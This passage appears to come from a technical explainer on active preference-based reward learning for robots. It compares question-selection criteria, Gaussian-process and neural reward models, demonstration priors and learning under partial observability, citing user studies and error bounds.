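When a question compares a path with itself, the program can't predict the answer, but the person can only choose at random. Both terms are 1 bit, so they cancel and the answer gives no information. This is the worst possible question because information can't be negative.

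An older criterion, *volume removal*, gives the same useless question the highest possible score. It favours questions whose answers are expected to remove the most probability from the candidate rewards, measured before the program rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the two paths are identical, each answer has a probability of one half under every candidate, so either answer halves every candidate's probability. The criterion counts this as a large removal, but rescaling restores the original probabilities. *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) contains the proof and an example of a question that is nearly as bad. To learn how fast a car should merge, a program could ask whether a driver prefers 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. This question splits a range of 20 to 30 in half, but no driver could answer it.

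The 2021 study also tested both criteria on people, using linear rewards. Fifteen participants answered questions about simulated driving and throwing tasks, and twelve answered questions about a real robot arm. Participants found the questions chosen for their information significantly easier to answer in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

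### The mini-golf study

Bıyık and colleagues tested their 2020 method on the mini-golf task, with a Fetch robot and the ten people who had scored the eight targets from 2 to 9. There are $8! = 40{,}320$ ways to assign those scores, so identifying a person's ranking takes $\log_2(40{,}320) \approx 15.3$ bits. Each method received 15 answers, which can distinguish at most $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ rankings, so no method could have recovered every possible ranking, even from people who never made mistakes. At 0.406 bits per answer, the best rate in the table above, identifying a ranking would take 38 answers.

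Finding the best target takes only 3 bits of information, so a robot can learn to make a good shot long before it has learned the whole ranking. But the robot in this study had only the speed and angle of its shots, not the locations of the targets, so it had to learn a reward over those two quantities.

Each person answered 50 questions in mixed order, 15 for each of three methods and 5 random ones for testing. The robot then took the best shot according to each learned reward, and the person rated each shot from 1 to 9.

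| Method | Test answers predicted | Average rating of the shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Linear reward, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |

The first method was significantly better than the other two on both measures. The accuracy figures come from only 50 test answers. The first method predicted 37 correctly, the other two predicted 31 each, and guessing would get about 25. The ratings are more convincing because they differ more between methods and concern what the robot would actually do. They are also numerical scores, which the method was designed to avoid, but someone rating three shots in a row has less time to change their standards.

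The linear reward did badly because it couldn't represent a preference for a target in the middle of the range, just as it couldn't represent the driver's preference for moderate speed. Unless a weight is exactly zero, a linear reward is highest at an extreme speed and an extreme angle, so its best shot is at a corner of the range. People whose favourite target was near a corner sometimes rated the linear method highly. The method also produced worse questions, because it kept generating shots near the boundary.

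A linear reward with the squares of speed and angle as extra features could have peaked at any combination of speed and angle, just as adding $v^2$ solved the driver's problem. But it would have only one peak, so it still couldn't represent most rankings of eight scattered targets. The study therefore shows that the Gaussian process beats a linear reward over the same two features, but not how it compares with a carefully designed linear reward.

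### What flexibility costs

Bıyık and colleagues varied the true reward in simulations of two tasks, driving (with four features) and throwing an object into a basket (with two). When the true reward was a quadratic function of the features, the Gaussian process predicted choices better than the linear method, whose results varied widely from run to run. When the true reward was linear, the linear method learned faster, but the Gaussian process caught up. Choosing questions for how informative they would be clearly worked better than choosing them at random. Each of these results comes from only five runs.

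The journal version, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023), *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, added a swimming robot with ten features, which were averages of its angles, velocities and torques. When the true reward for this robot was linear, the Gaussian process still did worse than the linear method after 200 answers. Dividing each feature's range into quarters, as before, gives more than a million regions to learn about. Most trajectories are then unlike anything the person has judged, so assuming that similar trajectories have similar rewards helps little.

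So the method solves the problem of restrictive rewards only if someone has already reduced the task to a few features. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that using the whole trajectory as its own feature list is unrealistic. A missing feature is also as harmful here as in a linear reward. If the feature list leaves out distance from the laptop, two paths that differ only in that distance have identical features. The program then calculates that comparing them would yield no information, so it never requests the one comparison that could reveal the missing feature.

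Computing time is another limit. Choosing one question from a set of 1,000 trajectories took about 80 seconds, so 200 questions would take more than four hours. Each comparison also adds two rows to the matrix $K$, so the method slows down as answers accumulate, just as Levine and colleagues' method slowed down with more demonstrations.

The 2023 version includes a much faster variant for people who only need one good trajectory in a fixed setting. One of the two trajectories in each question is always the program's current best guess, so the program only has to search for the other, which takes 0.12 seconds. Early on, the variant also needed fewer questions to find good driving and swimming trajectories, because it didn't ask which of two bad trajectories was worse. In the driving task, the original method eventually found better trajectories, probably because the variant sometimes neglected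 a region that it had wrongly estimated to be poor. The variant was also much worse at predicting choices between other trajectories, so the reward it learned would be bad to reuse on a different desk.

### Starting from a demonstration

Even a clumsy demonstration can carry more than one bit. It may show at once that the owner wants the cup to go around the laptop, which leaves the comparisons to settle how wide the detour should be. The method in the 2021 study, DemPref, works this way with a linear reward. The demonstrations give each set of weights $w$ a starting probability

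$$b_0(w) \propto P(w)\,\exp\Big(\beta_D\, w\cdot\sum_{j} f(\tau_j)\Big),$$

where $f(\tau_j)$ lists the feature totals of demonstration $j$ and $\beta_D$ sets how far the program trusts demonstrations. Each answer then multiplies the probability of $w$ by the probability of that answer under $w$.

In three simulated tasks, one demonstration and 10 comparisons produced weights as accurate as 20 to 35 comparisons alone. More demonstrations didn't always help. For a simulated robot arm, learning was slower with three demonstrations than with one, though still faster than with none. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is to give good demonstrations in that task.

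They also argue that demonstrations should come first. A demonstration provides the same information whenever the person gives it, but a program that has already seen it can choose better questions. They present this as a theorem about whole sequences of questions, but the argument is sound only for the next question. The program picks its questions one at a time, and the best next question isn't always part of the best sequence. In simulations, starting with the demonstration was consistently better by a small margin.

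Fifteen people then taught a real seven-jointed robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. They used both DemPref, with one demonstration and 15 comparisons, and ordinary IRL, with five demonstrations. They thought the DemPref robot did the task better, and more of them would choose that system again. In several cases the IRL robot didn't head for the goal at all, because its learned reward put too much weight on avoiding the block. But participants gave the demonstrations with a keyboard, which many found hard, so the test favoured DemPref, which needed fewer demonstrations. They didn't find DemPref significantly easier to use, and some complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for each question.

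A careless demonstration can also mislead the program about what to ask. Suppose the owner focuses on the laptop while demonstrating and forgets about the person sitting nearby. The starting probabilities then wrongly favor rewards in which distance from people hardly matters, and the first few answers are spent correcting this. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu correct the starting probabilities before asking anything. Their program keeps what the demonstrations showed about features the demonstrator handled consistently and discards what they showed about relevant features the demonstrator handled poorly. It assumes that features a language model considers irrelevant have weights near zero. It also tells the demonstrator which features it is unsure about and asks them to focus on those.

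In simulation, the corrected starting point did up to 30.8% better than the standard one when there were few questions. In a user study, both the correction and the explanations significantly improved the learned rewards, and they worked best together. The explanations carry a risk because the program assumes that a person told to focus on certain features ignores all the others. If the language model wrongly labels a relevant feature as irrelevant, no answer can correct the mistake.

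### Neural rewards without predefined features

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) replaces the feature list with neural networks that take in the robot's state. The networks learn from people's direct comparisons and from demonstrations and corrections that have been converted into comparisons. For each demonstration, the program generates smooth random distortions of the path and trains the networks to give the original a higher return than the distortions. When a person pushes the arm onto a better path, the networks are trained to score the corrected stretch higher than both the robot's original movement and distortions of the correction.

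The program trains three networks on the same data, then asks about pairs of trajectories where each network is confident but they disagree about which is better. Asking about a pair on which all three agree would add little information. This is the same information criterion as before, with three networks approximating the full range of plausible rewards. The robot then directly computes the path with the highest learned return instead of learning by trial and error, which could be unsafe next to a person.

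Fifteen people tested the method on a robot arm with seven joints. Each taught it one of three tasks, such as keeping the arm away from the user, with two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons. With the method, the robot came closer to the intended behaviour than it did with AIRL or with an earlier method that combined demonstrations and comparisons for Atari games. Behaviour cloning with corrections was significantly worse on only one task. Only five people taught each task, and AIRL normally trains on far more than six inputs.

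Mehta and Losey compared the neural networks with DemPref by simulating 500 people whose rewards were weighted sums of three features. Each person gave one demonstration and ten comparisons. DemPref did better than the networks when its feature list included all three features. When one was missing, it did worse than the networks and got worse with more comparisons. It attributed every answer to the two features on its list, as the driving program did when it treated narrow roads as school roads.

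In another simulation, Mehta and Losey compared their neural networks with Bobu and colleagues' feature-trace method, using one demonstration and 19 corrections. When the robot already had every feature, the feature-based method needed no traces and did as well or better. When one feature was missing, the neural networks did better on all three tasks, even though the feature-based method received ten extra traces to learn that feature. This qualifies the earlier finding that taught features produce more accurate rewards than deep IRL. A neural network can learn from corrections what to avoid, which it can't learn from expert demonstrations alone.

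The method still assumes that people's demonstrations are better than nearby alternatives. Someone who can't reach across a table will always demonstrate a path that stops halfway. Mehta and Losey suggest that comparisons could reveal this bias, because the same person can easily judge a path that goes all the way, but they leave this to future work.

### How many comparisons a neural reward needs

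In the best-known early study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues used about 700 human comparisons for each simulated robot task, about 5,500 for each Atari game, and about 900 to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. These numbers are far below the tens of thousands that neural rewards typically need, according to the 2023 paper by Bıyık and colleagues. They are still much larger than the 15 in the mini-golf study, but a golf shot has only two features, whereas the Atari rewards had to work from screen images.

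Choosing questions well is harder for neural networks, because the program needs many plausible rewards to calculate how informative a question would be. Training several separate networks is the usual solution, but it is slow. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, track the uncertainty in only a few directions. They write the network's weights as

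$$\theta = \theta_* + A z,$$

where $\theta_*$ comes from brief initial training, $A$ is a fixed matrix and $z$ is a short list of numbers. A network with 10,000 weights would need a covariance matrix with 100 million entries. If $z$ has 50 numbers, 2,500 entries are enough. After each answer, an *extended Kalman filter*, a standard method for updating an estimate from noisy measurements, adjusts the mean and covariance of $z$. The program can then quickly generate as many plausible networks as it needs.

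On standard simulated robot datasets, some with camera images, this method needed no more comparisons than four other ways of estimating uncertainty, and it ran much faster. Policies trained on the learned rewards were about as good as those from the other methods, so the main gain is in speed and the number of comparisons. The savings depend on whether the few directions in $A$ include the ones that matter for the person's preferences.

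Getting more information from each question also reduces the number of questions needed. A ranking of four trajectories can carry up to $\log_2(4!) \approx 4.6$ bits, and *Improving through Interaction* (2026) learns from such rankings, using features a network extracted from the trajectories. The person must study four trajectories instead of two, so the gain per minute is smaller than the gain per question. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) starts from an existing reward and uses comparisons only to learn a correction. For the coffee task, an engineer could write a reward for reaching the far side of the desk, and the owner's comparisons would add the part about the laptop.

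A question can also be uninformative because the environment offers no choice that would reveal the expert's preferences. No pair of paths through the corridor could have shown what the expert thought of the locked room. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025) let the program design the environment as well. It takes several rewards that fit the answers so far, works out the best trajectory under each, and looks for an environment where these trajectories differ in informative ways. This improved the learned rewards in grid worlds and in route planning on real street maps, and the rewards carried over to other environments.

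*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses a model that processes images and text, instead of a person, to compare or rank a simulated robot's attempts. This makes it practical to collect thousands of labels, but like the scores of pretrained reward models, they can't reflect a preference that the owner never put into words.

### When the robot cannot see everything

All these methods assume that the program has the true features of the trajectories being compared, but often it has to estimate them. Suppose the owner minds a full cup near the laptop but not an empty one, and the robot can estimate how full the cup is only from its weight. The program then uses a *belief*, which is the probability that the cup is full given everything the robot has sensed.

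Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analysed what happens when these beliefs come from an imperfect model of the environment. They assume a linear reward with $d$ features and a limited number of hidden states. With $N$ comparisons, and leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on the error in the reward's weights has the form

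$$\frac{\sqrt d}{\rho\sqrt N} + \sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

$\varepsilon$ bounds the average error in the beliefs, and $\rho$ depends on how large returns can be. More comparisons shrink the first term but not the second.

In the coffee cup example, suppose two runs pass equally close to the laptop. A correct model would put the chance of a full cup at 0.9 in the first run and 0.1 in the second. The owner chooses according to these probabilities, with a penalty of 2 for a cup that is certainly full. The difference in reward is $2 \times 0.8 = 1.6$, so under the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ the owner prefers the second run 83% of the time. The robot's poor model gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 instead. To explain the same 83% with a difference of only 0.4, the program has to set the penalty to 4. More comparisons would only narrow the program's estimate around this wrong value. A better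 model of how weight relates to fullness would correct it.

Zolnouri and Cayci also show how the robot can learn such a model from its own records of actions and observations, and how the model's accuracy affects the accuracy of the learned reward. Their bound is too loose for estimating how many comparisons a real task needs. If every trajectory's return is between -5 and 5, $\rho$ can be as small as 0.00005, which makes the first term enormous unless $N$ is in the hundreds of millions.
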